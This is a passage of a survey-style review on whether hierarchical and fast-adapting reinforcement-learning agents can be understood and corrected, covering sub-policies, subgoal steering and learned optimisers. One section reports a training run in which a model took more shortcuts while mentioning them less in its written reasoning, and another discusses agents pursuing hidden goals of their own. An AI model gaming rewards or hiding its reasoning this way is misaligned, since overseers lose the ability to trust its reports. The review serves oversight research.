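In one study, 200 participants saw 20 examples of how a simple program labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. They then predicted how it would label new sentences and filled in a questionnaire about how predictable they found it. Adding random noise to the program made their predictions worse but did not lower their sense that it was predictable. Participants who saw the important words highlighted found the program more predictable than those who saw the same information as a bar chart, but they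 were no better at predicting it.

Across all participants, the correlation between how predictable people found the program and how well they predicted it was only 0.05. In a statistical model that also included trust, explanations and other factors, people who found the program more predictable made moderately better predictions, and those who trusted it more made worse ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program. In an earlier study with abstract shapes, where participants had no such intuitions, ratings of predictability did vary with how predictable the system was.

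## Whether sub-policies make an agent easier to understand and correct

Schuff and colleagues found almost no connection between how predictable people thought a program was and how well they could predict it. An agent that looks readable may therefore be no easier to predict, and the claim that hierarchy makes agents readable needs testing.

A robot that displays "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" seems much easier to follow than one that displays the force on each joint. Klissarov and colleagues use this example in their 2025 overview of the field. They suggest that hierarchy could provide "an interpretable interface for AI alignment", through which people follow an agent's decisions and give corrective feedback at the level of skills. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour.

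For such an interface to work, four things have to be true:

1. The agent's behaviour divides into parts that last long enough to follow.
2. Each part means something to the person watching.
3. The subgoal that the person reads is the one that drives the behaviour.
4. Changing the subgoal changes the behaviour as the person intended.

An agent can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, if a person can read every subgoal but cannot effectively change any of them, the interface helps them predict the agent's next actions but not correct them.

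### Parts that last

Training on return alone often fails to produce lasting sub-policies. When option-critic's options shrink to single steps, or one option takes over, an observer can't use the options to follow what the agent is doing.

Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, tried to prevent this by letting each option attend to different information. They gave each option *o* a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplied it entry by entry with the observation *s*:

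$$x_o = h_o \odot s$$

An option's internal policy, value and termination condition depend only on the masked observation x_o. For example, an option for putting on a coat could mask out the door. Training favours masks that differ from one another. In the four-room grid, it also favours masks that change little from one step to the next, which makes options last longer.

In one run on that grid, plain option-critic used one of its four options 88% of the time and never used two of the others. With masks, the shares ranged from 8% to 38%, and each option mostly kept to its own area. The options stayed in those areas as training continued, and after the researchers moved the goal or blocked a doorway. Option-critic's options kept changing even after performance levelled off. When options are stable, a person overseeing the agent can keep using what they have learned about each one.

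The masks are an imperfect guide to which option will run. One option clearly dominated in 68% of states, while two competed in most of the others. Chunduru and Precup also report a probability of 0.17 that an option runs in a state where its mask is below 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an agent choosing among four options at random.

They also tried a division that a person could read very easily, with each option confined to its own room. Agents learned more slowly with it than with learned masks or plain option-critic, probably because they could no longer choose between options in any room, so all four options had to be good.

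In their main Atari experiments, the masks applied to features inside the network rather than to areas of the screen, so they were harder to interpret. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers judged that one option "appears to focus" on fish and divers near the middle, and the other on the oxygen bar and new arrivals at the edges. This reading is reasonable, but they did not test whether other people would agree with it or could use it to predict what the agent would do.

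### Parts that mean something

Whether a part is readable depends partly on the reader. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an engineer, an end user and a legislator may need quite different things. It calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through it by hand, and *decomposable* if each part, including the inputs, makes intuitive sense. A small model with obscure inputs, for example, can be simulatable without being decomposable.

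*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a high-level policy that people can work through by hand. It replaces the usual neural network with a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a choice. The system first learns a numbered set of 8 or 16 skills from recordings of a robot arm. The tree then chooses a skill every ten steps, and a neural network turns that skill into movements. During training, each answer in the tree is a probability, so ordinary learning methods can adjust it. Afterwards, the researchers train a simpler tree to copy these choices using plain yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object's coordinate is above 0.01.

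The table compares this tree with SPiRL, which also chooses skills but uses a neural network, and with a movement tree, which has no skills and copies SPiRL's individual movements. The scores are the average number of completed subtasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. *Leaves* are the endpoints of a tree.

| Task | SPiRL | Movement tree (949–998 leaves) | SkillTree (64 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
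| Kitchen, easier sequence | 3.08 | 2.11 | 3.25 |
| Kitchen, harder sequence | 2.82 | 1.16 | 2.62 |
| Drawer, slider and lights | 2.80 | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

SkillTree did about as well as the neural network on the kitchen tasks. Its final tree had the advantage of copying only the more successful episodes, but the movement tree still did worse than SkillTree when given similarly selected data. This is good evidence that skills make a small, readable tree possible. On the easier kitchen sequence, a tree with only three levels of questions completed 3.03 subtasks on average.

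A three-level tree is simulatable, meaning that anyone can work out which skill it will choose, but its output is a number, such as "skill 7". To find out what each number meant, Wen and colleagues ran the skills one at a time and recorded which subtasks they completed. A single skill could complete several subtasks, with some more likely than others, so no skill meant only "open the microwave". The tree's outputs therefore correspond only loosely to human concepts.

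Wen and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2024 version of the paper that the low-level network remains unexplained. In a kitchen episode of 280 steps, the tree makes 28 choices, while the network produces nine numbers per step, or 2,520 in total. The tree might explain why the arm turned from the kettle to the burner, but not why it hit a cupboard on the way. The researchers measured how many subtasks the robot completed and how large the tree was, but not whether people could predict or correct the robot.

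A language model can give options names instead of numbers. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Office World, a grid where an agent delivers coffee and mail. The designers describe each situation with four facts: whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. If an option changes these from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), the language model names it "act(coffee, office)", using words from a short list in its instructions.

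This name describes what the option achieves but not how. The agent is supposed to avoid plants, but an option that went around them and one that went through them would have the same name, because none of the four facts concerns plants. Similarly, in the game Montezuma's Revenge, the language model gave one name to two options for moving from the right ladder to the middle ladder, although the agent was carrying a key in only one of them. Yao and colleagues considered this a success because the agent could reuse one skill in both situations. But an overseer might care a great deal about whether the agent has the key, so names that make skills easier to reuse can also make the agent harder to oversee.

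Yao and colleagues measured learning speed, rule violations and transfer between tasks, but not whether the names helped people understand the agent.

### Subgoals that the agent cannot reach

A subgoal can be clear and still be a poor guide to behaviour, because the agent may be unable to reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a grid game. The agent has to cross a field of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. Once it picks up either item, it cannot drop it.

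The agent plans with a *generator*, a network that proposes states to aim for. In one experiment, about 3% of its proposals were not real states of the game, such as a grid with no agent in it. About another 5% were real states that the agent could not reach from where it was, such as one in which it had no sword when it had already picked the sword up. Zhao and colleagues use the term *feasibility delusion* for an agent's mistaken estimate of whether it can reach a state.

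A planner may choose unreachable subgoals at higher rates than these, because it looks for subgoals that seem to lead to a high return, and an impossible shortcut can look better than any real route. Plans with several subgoals are also more likely to fail, since one impossible step is enough to block the whole plan. If 8% of subgoals were unreachable and a plan contained five independent ones, about a third of plans would include at least one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reports that agents pursuing such targets often behave erratically. A person who used the subgoal to predict the agent's behavior would then be wrong.

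The proposed remedy is a second network, the *evaluator*, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from state *s* to subgoal *g*. After each move to a new state *s′*, it updates its estimate:

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

D is 0 when the agent reaches the subgoal and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. For a subgoal three steps away, the estimate settles at 3. For an impossible subgoal, no state has a D of 0, so repeated updates raise the estimate until the agent can reject the subgoal as out of reach.

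The evaluator also needs training examples of impossible subgoals. A common training method takes states that the agent reached and treats them as if they had been its subgoals. An evaluator trained only on these successes would learn little about impossible subgoals. Zhao and colleagues therefore added subgoals proposed by the generator and states from other episodes of the same task. With the evaluator attached, two planning agents chose fewer impossible subgoals and did better on unfamiliar layouts.

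An overseer could use an evaluator like this to check whether a displayed subgoal is reliable, or whether a subgoal they want to set is reachable. It would not show whether reaching the subgoal was a good idea. The tests also took place in small grids, where the researchers could calculate exactly which states were reachable, and this is much harder in a realistic environment.

### Subgoals that drive behaviour

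The subgoal people see also has to be the one the agent is acting on. Kobayashi and colleagues provided some evidence of this for subgoals decoded from a network's internal activity. When they changed the relevant internal variable, the agent headed somewhere else. The connection is less certain when a language model writes its subgoal as text. In HiPER, for instance, the model writes a subgoal and then an action, but nothing forces the action to follow from the subgoal, so the model could write "find the cup" and act on a plan it never wrote down.

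Training can make written text a worse guide to behaviour. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

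An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts taken, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

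Google's result concerns reasoning in general and comes from one small run, so it does not establish that written subgoals would become misleading in the same way. But there is reason to worry, because HiPER gives subgoals credit for the reward that follows, which means training already shapes their wording. If designers also penalised subgoals that looked bad to an overseer, the model might learn to write better-looking subgoals without changing its actions.

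Some of the agent's relevant thinking may never appear in text, but an overseer can still test a written subgoal by editing it and checking whether the agent's next actions change. If they don't, the text is only a commentary on the behaviour and can't be used to control it.

### Changing the subgoal

The best evidence that people can redirect an agent through its subgoals also comes from Kobayashi and colleagues. They switched subgoals on by hand and got the grid agent to complete a sequence it had not practised. Steering worked much less well with the simulated ant, which usually failed to reach the intended colour on new layouts.

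A correction also has to last. Some goal-conditioned agents choose a new subgoal at every step, and small language models trained with HiPER often replaced their subgoals after a single turn. If an overseer changes only the current subgoal, such an agent may discard the correction almost immediately. A lasting correction has to change how the high-level policy chooses. In principle, this is simple with SkillTree, since a person could edit one leaf of the tree so that a different skill runs in that situation. Wen and colleagues did not try such edits.

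Sometimes the fault is in the sub-policy itself. If a robot scratches every door it opens, choosing different subgoals can only keep it away from doors, so someone has to retrain the door-opening skill. Klissarov and colleagues compare this advantage of hierarchy to modular software, where a programmer can repair one module without rewriting the rest. The comparison holds only if the repaired skill still does what the rest of the agent relies on. The high-level policy learned its choices with the old skill, and a more careful one may take longer or leave the robot standing in a different place. The designer has to test the whole agent again after the repair.

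### Safe options and unsafe combinations

Designers can also build safety into the options. One attempt is safe option-critic, which Mila's page *Arushi Jain* summarises. It treats behaviour as safe if it avoids states where the outcomes of actions are very uncertain. In outline, training maximises

$$J(\theta) - \psi\, U(\theta)$$

where J is the expected return, U measures uncertainty in the return, and ψ sets how much return the agent should give up to reduce it. Suppose one option always earns 10, while another earns 0 or 24 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 12, but its standard deviation is also 12. If U is the standard deviation and ψ is 0.1, the second option scores 10.8 and wins. If ψ is 0.2, it scores 9.6 and loses.

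In tests that included grid worlds and three Atari games, the method reduced the variance of returns and compared favourably with options trained without the penalty. The lower variance makes an agent's success easier to predict. But low uncertainty is a narrow definition of safety. An option that breaks a vase every time has a certain outcome, so the penalty does not discourage it.

Yao and colleagues instead let people state what the agent must avoid. In their version of Montezuma's Revenge, the instruction was "Do not touch the stone". A language model identifies the forbidden object, and a program checks each new state. If the agent has touched the object, the program imposes a penalty and ends the episode. Violations became more frequent over roughly the first 700,000 steps and stopped by about 1.5 million. The agent learned the rule by breaking it many times, which is acceptable in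 a game but not with a fragile or dangerous object.

Even if every option is safe on its own, the agent as a whole may not be, partly because small risks add up. If each option has a 1% chance of causing damage whenever it runs, and the risks are independent, an agent that runs 50 options has about a 40% chance of causing damage at least once.

The order of the options can also create a danger that none of them poses alone. A kitchen robot might have one option for mopping the floor and another for carrying a pan of hot oil. A designer could test both on a dry floor and find them safe, but if the robot mops first, it then carries the oil across a wet floor. Testing each option separately would not reveal this problem, because it arises when one option changes the conditions in which the next one runs.

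A suitable initiation set would prevent this accident by allowing the robot to carry hot oil only when the floor is dry. But the designer has to foresee the problem, and the robot has to be able to detect a wet floor. Many methods let every option start in any state, which removes this protection.

Other harms build up over time. A robot can safely turn on a burner or leave the kitchen, but leaving for an hour with the burner on may start a fire. A program that checks each state for forbidden objects would miss this unless it also checked for unattended burners. There are also too many possible sequences to test them all in advance. SkillTree's kitchen, with 16 skills and 28 choices per episode, allows about 5 × 10³³. Safety rules therefore have to cover the high-level policy as well as the options, by restricting which option may follow which or by monitoring the options' combined effects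 while the agent works.

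## What a fast-adapting agent computes

The designers of a hierarchical agent at least know where to look for its sub-policies. They have no such starting point with an agent like RL², which adapts by changing a hidden state whose contents nobody designed. Researchers have offered two broad accounts of what such an agent computes. The reassuring one is that training pushes it towards the best possible use of evidence, which an observer could in principle work out without looking inside the agent. In the other, more worrying account, the agent comes to run its own search, possibly for a goal that its designers did not choose.

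### Why training favours Bayesian behaviour

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reassuring account, in which a network can learn to make Bayesian predictions without ever calculating with Bayes' rule. A network trained to predict coin flips illustrates the argument. Before each sequence, the training program draws a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The network is not given this chance. Coins that favour heads are overrepresented among the training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, and the next flip in those sequences comes up heads 60% of the time. The network minimises its prediction error by learning this figure, which is also what Bayes' rule gives, (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). It only has to learn how often heads follows each history.

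In general, the best prediction is

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_c P(c \mid h)\, P(x \mid c, h)$$

where *h* is the history so far, *x* is the next observation and *c* is the task, here the coin. P(c | h) is the *posterior* probability of the task, meaning its probability once the history has been taken into account.

The network only needs to store the tally of heads and tails, not the order of the flips. Ten flips can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 possible tallies. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this task and plotted its hidden states, the pattern closely resembled the ideal diagram of tallies.

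For agents that act, Ortega and colleagues describe two training schemes. In one, an expert who knows the task supplies the best action at every step, and the agent learns to predict the expert's choice. The trained agent then follows

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_c P(c \mid h)\, \pi^*_c(a \mid h)$$

where π*_c is the expert's policy for task *c*. This averages the best action over all the possible tasks, weighted by their posterior probability. Statisticians call it *Thompson sampling*. After one pull of the two-armed bandit, a Thompson-sampling agent picks each arm with the probability that it is the better one, much as PEARL does when it draws a guess about the task.

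The other scheme needs no expert. The agent learns from reward, as RL² does, and the optimum is to choose the action with the highest expected return:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_c P(c \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid c, h, a\,]$$

Here *G* is the reward the agent will collect from now on if it keeps choosing this way. Only this second rule is Bayes-optimal.

The two rules lead to very different behaviour in the eleven-armed bandit. An expert who already knew which arm pays best would never pull the one that pays little but reveals the answer, so Thompson sampling gives that arm a probability of zero. An agent using Thompson sampling instead tries the ordinary arms until it finds the good one. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the informative arm first and earns nearly twice as much on average. The agent that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained did the same, so averaging over best actions would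 have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

If training reaches the optimum, an observer who knows the task distribution can calculate what the agent will do after any history, at least when there is a single best action. Ortega and colleagues call reaching the optimum a very strong assumption. RL² did not reach it on 50-armed bandits, where the outer loop did not find a better strategy that the network could represent.

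The account also assumes that training could have produced the agent's actual task. Suppose the two-armed bandit agent meets a machine on which neither arm ever pays. A failure on the left arm is evidence for the right arm, and a failure on the right arm cancels that evidence, so the agent returns to even odds after every two pulls. It uses its evidence correctly but never concludes that the machine is broken, because its prior rules that out. A real network might behave differently, because its response to histories it never met in training depends on how it generalises.

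### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the account on tasks simple enough for them to calculate the optimum. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps, and trained ten recurrent networks per task.

The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent, both in the probabilities they gave at each step of the prediction tasks and in the rewards they earned on the bandits. The bandit comparison used rewards because several policies can be equally good. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour.

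Two systems can produce the same outputs by different means, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states, using an idea from theoretical computer science. One system *simulates* another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first that gives the same output, and both systems then move to corresponding states. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the states in each direction.

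The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the reverse did not always hold. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain more information than the task requires. "Heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the same tally, so they leave the optimal agent in the same state. They may leave a trained network in two different states, in which case no fixed mapping can translate the optimal agent's state into the network's.

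The internal comparison is weaker evidence than the behavioural one. The states of untrained networks could often be translated about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to map each history to a different state, so a translator can recover any information required for the match. A good match between states therefore proves little unless the outputs match too.

The results also leave open whether the networks search for good actions. In a bandit with two arms, each of which either gives a reward or doesn't, the best choice depends only on the number of successes and failures on each arm. An agent with 20 pulls can face at most 8,855 different tallies when choosing an arm. A table listing the best arm for each tally would play perfectly without comparing plans.

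### From adaptation to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A *learned optimiser*, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that does such a search itself.

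For agents that adapt quickly, the argument runs as follows:

1. Varied tasks reward policies that use their history.
2. Such a policy runs a learning algorithm in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, while its weights stay fixed.
3. That algorithm searches or plans.
4. It may do so for an objective of its own.

The conclusion is alarming because of the fourth premise, but the evidence for that premise comes from experiments on agents' goals rather than on how they compute.

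Hubinger and colleagues' main reason for expecting search is that it copes well with variety. To do well on a task, something has to narrow down all the possible policies to a good one. Training can do this in advance, or the agent can do it on the spot. They measure the narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Suppose training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of those bits on building an agent that supplies *x* bits of its own in any situation, and it divides the rest among the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

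$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With one situation, the best *x* is only 0.05, so nearly all of the situation's bits should come directly from training. With 100 situations, the best *x* is 5, and each situation gets 12.5 bits instead of the 10 it would get from training alone. With 200 situations, all of *P* should go toward the agent's own ability, which doubles each situation's share from 5 bits to 10.

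Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It also counts any narrowing-down as optimisation, though an agent can narrow things down without searching. For example, the stay-or-switch rule only reacts to the last reward, yet it finds the better of two arms 90% of the time after a single pull. So the model supports the second premise at least as well as the third.

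Their other main reason is that search can be a compact solution. For a long enough maze, a list of every turn takes up more room than a general program for finding a path. Training that favours simple solutions might therefore produce a searching agent even if the agent only ever trained on one maze. Memory also helps, because it lets the agent spread a long computation over many steps.

Other considerations make it less likely that training will produce a search procedure. Penalising slow computation favours good rules of thumb worked out in advance. Training also changes the weights in small steps, so it might never reach a complete search procedure if a partial one is useless. Hubinger and colleagues did not test this experimentally, partly because they expected learned optimisers mainly in more advanced systems. They thought RL² and similar work came closer to producing such optimisers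 than any other machine-learning research at the time.

### Is learning within the task the default?

RL² was designed to produce an agent that learns, but *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that ordinary reinforcement learning meets the same conditions. The essay lists four: the agent's observations are related to reward, they are related to its own past actions, it has a memory, and it trains on a distribution of tasks.

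Most games and robot tasks meet the first two conditions. The most capable agents generally need memory, and an agent without it can sometimes store information in its surroundings, as a person might leave a note on a desk. A distribution of tasks seems less common, although even a single maze becomes one if the agent starts each episode in a random place. Conjecture concedes that this last point is "somewhat pedantic". The agent does have to work out where it is each time, but that is learning only in a weak sense.

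Ortega and colleagues reached the related conclusion that training a predictor with finite memory on one endless stream of data can act like training it on many tasks. Such a predictor must keep returning to at least one of its memory states. Each return in effect starts a new sequence, and the source of the data may be in a different condition each time. They warned that designers cannot easily control what a system learns in this way.

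These arguments make the second premise plausible for a very wide range of agents, partly because the premise requires little. If adjusting to a starting position counts as running a learning algorithm, then nearly every agent with a memory runs one, and the fact that an agent runs one is no evidence about whether it plans.

### What behaviour cannot show

The same point applies to experiments in which a network with frozen weights explores a bandit and then settles on the best arm. Basic theory predicts this behaviour. The agent can't see which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on earlier rewards, just as a robot needs memory to tell two identical halls apart, and reinforcement learning is a method for finding good policies. Anyone who accepts both points should have expected the result, so it should barely change their estimate of how likely networks are to search. A learned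 optimiser is defined by its internal algorithm, which the behaviour doesn't reveal, because the table with 8,855 entries would behave the same way.

This reply is less convincing for harder tasks. It is hard to imagine how an agent could reliably solve mazes it has never seen without something like search. But that is only weak evidence that the agent searches, and in at least one case researchers looked inside an agent and found that it used another method.

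Conjecture offered three reasons to expect planning in larger agents, and called them "only weak indications". The first is that some agents already behaved as if they planned. The second is that the human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, may work somewhat like RL². The third, which Conjecture treated as the most convincing, comes from Ortega and colleagues' formula for averaging the best action over possible tasks. An agent might approximate that average by imagining a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and weighing up the results, which would look a lot like planning.

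The formula describes Thompson sampling, so it is the wrong one for RL². The argument still holds, because a Bayes-optimal choice depends even more on future consequences, including what the agent will learn. But a formula for the best choice doesn't determine how a network finds that choice. Conjecture acknowledges that a network might instead learn rules of thumb that approximate the whole sum at once.

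### Learning signals inside a language model

Researchers have since looked inside several networks. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for the *temporal-difference error*. This is the bracketed part of the cleaning robot's update rule, r + γV(s′) − V(s). It is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated and negative when they turn out worse.

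In the main task, the model chose left or right twice per episode and received a reward only after the second choice. Its prompt included the earlier episodes. After seven episodes of random moves, the model did significantly better than chance and often found the best policy, while an eight-billion-parameter version did not. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from temporal-difference errors, fitted the large model's choices better than a version of Q-learning that considers only immediate rewards did.

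The researchers then trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent the residual stream as a combination of a few active features. One feature, in a layer slightly before the middle of the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Setting it to zero made the model significantly worse at the task and its choices less like those of Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in the same layer least related to the error did not make the choices less like those of Q-learning.

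They found similar signals when the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid. The model predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was doing more than continuing a pattern of moves. Switching off four features related to the error clearly reduced its accuracy, while switching off four unrelated features had very little effect.

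This is good evidence for the second premise in a large language model, because when the researchers changed the signal, the behaviour changed too. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the feature's variation unexplained, and Demircan and colleagues did not work out how the model computes the signal. They also trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they could not tell whether the model uses the same features in other tasks.

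The finding has little bearing on the third premise. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value without looking ahead, so an agent could learn this way indefinitely without planning.

### Learning one written step at a time

The signals in Llama arise within the network's layers. A model that reasons in a chain of thought can also carry out a calculation across the steps it generates, because each step becomes input for the next. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, proved that this can amount to a learning algorithm. They studied a transformer with one simplified layer that estimates the value function of a fixed policy from a record of past steps. It describes each state by a list of features *x* and estimates the state's value as x·w, where *w* is a list of coefficients. With suitable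 parameters, each new step in the chain of thought is exactly

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \text{mean}_j(\delta_j x_j), \qquad \delta_j = r_j + \gamma\,(w \cdot x'_j) - w \cdot x_j$$

Here δ_j is the temporal-difference error for step *j* of the record, in which the agent left a state with features x_j, received reward r_j and entered a state with features x′_j. The mean covers the whole record, so the model goes through all its experience again each time it writes a step.

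Suppose there is only one state, with a single feature equal to 1 and a reward of 1 at every step. If γ is 0.9, the state's true value is 10. Starting from zero with α equal to 1, the chain of thought produces estimates of 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, each step removing a tenth of the remaining error. With a realistic record, the error falls in a similar way until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience, which longer reasoning cannot lower.

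Xie and colleagues also proved that these parameters minimise a natural training objective as the chain of thought grows long. The proof does not guarantee that training will find them, but in small experiments, networks trained without constraints on their parameters ended up close to the predicted pattern.

The result is an exact but narrow example of the second premise. The model estimates the value of a policy that someone else chose, and does not pick actions or plan. Its "thoughts" are lists of numbers, so the proof may not apply to reasoning in English.

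### Finding the way without planning a route

Mazes are a better test of planning. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on open five-by-five grids and, separately, on tree-shaped mazes. For each environment, the model received a record of earlier exploration and had to choose the best move from a given place. Places looked different in every test environment, so the model had to work out the layout from the record.

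In the grids, the model often went directly to the reward when the record contained only one visit to it. When the record showed a roundabout route, the model took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

Researchers had inferred from the shortcuts earlier meta-RL agents took that those agents were planning, and Fang and Rajan tested this inference directly. An agent that plans a route when it chooses a move has to look up the places in between, but their model still chose correctly when they blocked its access to those places in the record. Its choices depended mainly on entries near its current position and near the reward. It didn't seem to rely on ordinary value estimates either. In the branching mazes, Fang and Rajan could recover reliable values from the network only within two or three steps of the reward.

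In the grids, the model appears to give each place a pair of coordinates, calculate the direction from its position to the reward, and move that way. This explains the shortcuts. It also lets an observer predict that a wall across the direct line would probably stop the model from reaching the reward, a prediction that behaviour alone would not have suggested.

In the branching mazes, the agent seems to mark every step in the record on the path between the entrance and the reward. If its current place is on the marked path, it follows the marks, and otherwise it heads back towards the entrance. Heading back works as a default because the agent needs to move deeper into the test maze from only six of its 127 places.

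Fang and Rajan conclude that the model does not plan in the usual sense. But it marks the path by tracing connections backwards from the reward, which one could fairly call a search. It does this while processing the record and stores the result, so it doesn't need to search when it chooses an action. Whether this counts against the third premise depends on whether the search has to happen at the moment of decision. The result is also limited as evidence about meta-RL, because Fang and Rajan trained the model to copy the best action rather than to earn reward. They accept that other settings might produce more conventional planning.

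### A planner in Sokoban

One of Conjecture's weak indications came from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. These agents played better when researchers gave them extra time to compute, as a planner would. Conjecture wanted someone to check whether they planned. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an agent of the same type.

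The agent is a recurrent network that updates its memory three times before each move. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, and nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. But its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, which probably made planning easier to learn.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square from the agent's memory: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both depend on moves the agent has yet to make. Probes trained on the memory did far better than probes trained only on the board.

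When drawn as arrows, these predictions usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though often with flaws such as a missing arrow. As the agent computed, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts growing at once. This growth from both ends resembles bidirectional search, a standard way of finding a path. In one example, the agent started on a short route that turned out to be impossible and replaced it with a longer one.

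Bush and colleagues could then steer the agent into forming and carrying out different plans by altering the ones in its memory. This is the most important evidence because it shows that the agent acts on the plans. The agent also began to benefit from extra computing time at the same point in training that the plans appeared.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it rests on examples like the abandoned short route. It is also unclear whether the agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The probes detected plans but did not test for a score that the agent might use to compare them.

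An agent that has learned to plan can take a route nobody has seen it take before, so its past behaviour is a poorer guide to what it will do next. But an observer who can read the plan can predict many of the agent's moves in advance. In this agent, very small probes were enough to read much of the plan.

### Where each premise holds

The first premise is secure because it follows from the theory of partial observability and experiments support it. When Rentschler and Roberts changed the bandit after every episode, so that history was useless, their language model did not learn to explore. The evidence on the second and third premises comes from very different systems.

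| System | Does it learn within the task? | Does it search or plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks on simple tasks (Mikulik and colleagues) | Yes, almost optimally | Unknown; a table of tallies would be enough |
| Llama 3 70B (Demircan and colleagues) | Yes, using something like a temporal-difference error | Not tested |
| One-layer transformer with chain of thought (Xie and colleagues) | Yes, but it only estimates values | No |
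| Three-layer transformer in mazes (Fang and Rajan) | Yes | Not when it chooses; it may search earlier |
| Recurrent Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes, although the evidence on evaluation is weaker |

The second premise now has direct support in networks ranging from one layer to 70 billion parameters. The third has strong support in one agent, but that agent played Sokoban, where the rules never change and the whole board is visible, so it had little to learn during an episode. None of these studies shows one network learning an unfamiliar task in its activations and then planning with what it has learned. The theorems about world models don't show this either, because an agent can contain a model of its environment without using it to plan.

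LaMer, the language model that Jiang and colleagues trained over linked attempts, comes closer, because it did much better in Sokoban when given the reflections and plans it had written after earlier failures. But an overseer can read those plans, whereas the argument about learned optimisers mainly concerns hidden search that nobody asked for.

A more decisive experiment would apply Bush and colleagues' methods to an agent like AdA, which has to discover hidden rules and act on them. Researchers would look for a plan in AdA's memory, check whether the plan changed when AdA discovered a new rule, and edit the plan to see whether AdA's behaviour changed to match. This would be harder than in Sokoban, where the memory is laid out like the board and what a plan should contain is fairly obvious.

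The fourth premise would still matter if the result were negative. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would give an agent a coherent objective, but they were unsure whether search was necessary or sufficient for that. An agent that uses only rules of thumb might still competently pursue the wrong goal.

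## Which goals an adapting agent pursues, and whether they can be controlled

Whether or not an agent contains a learned optimiser, an observer needs to know how well the training reward predicts the agent's later behaviour. The prediction can fail because the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training, because a change in the training method rewarded the agent for influencing its own future inputs, or because something the agent has seen since training changed its behaviour.

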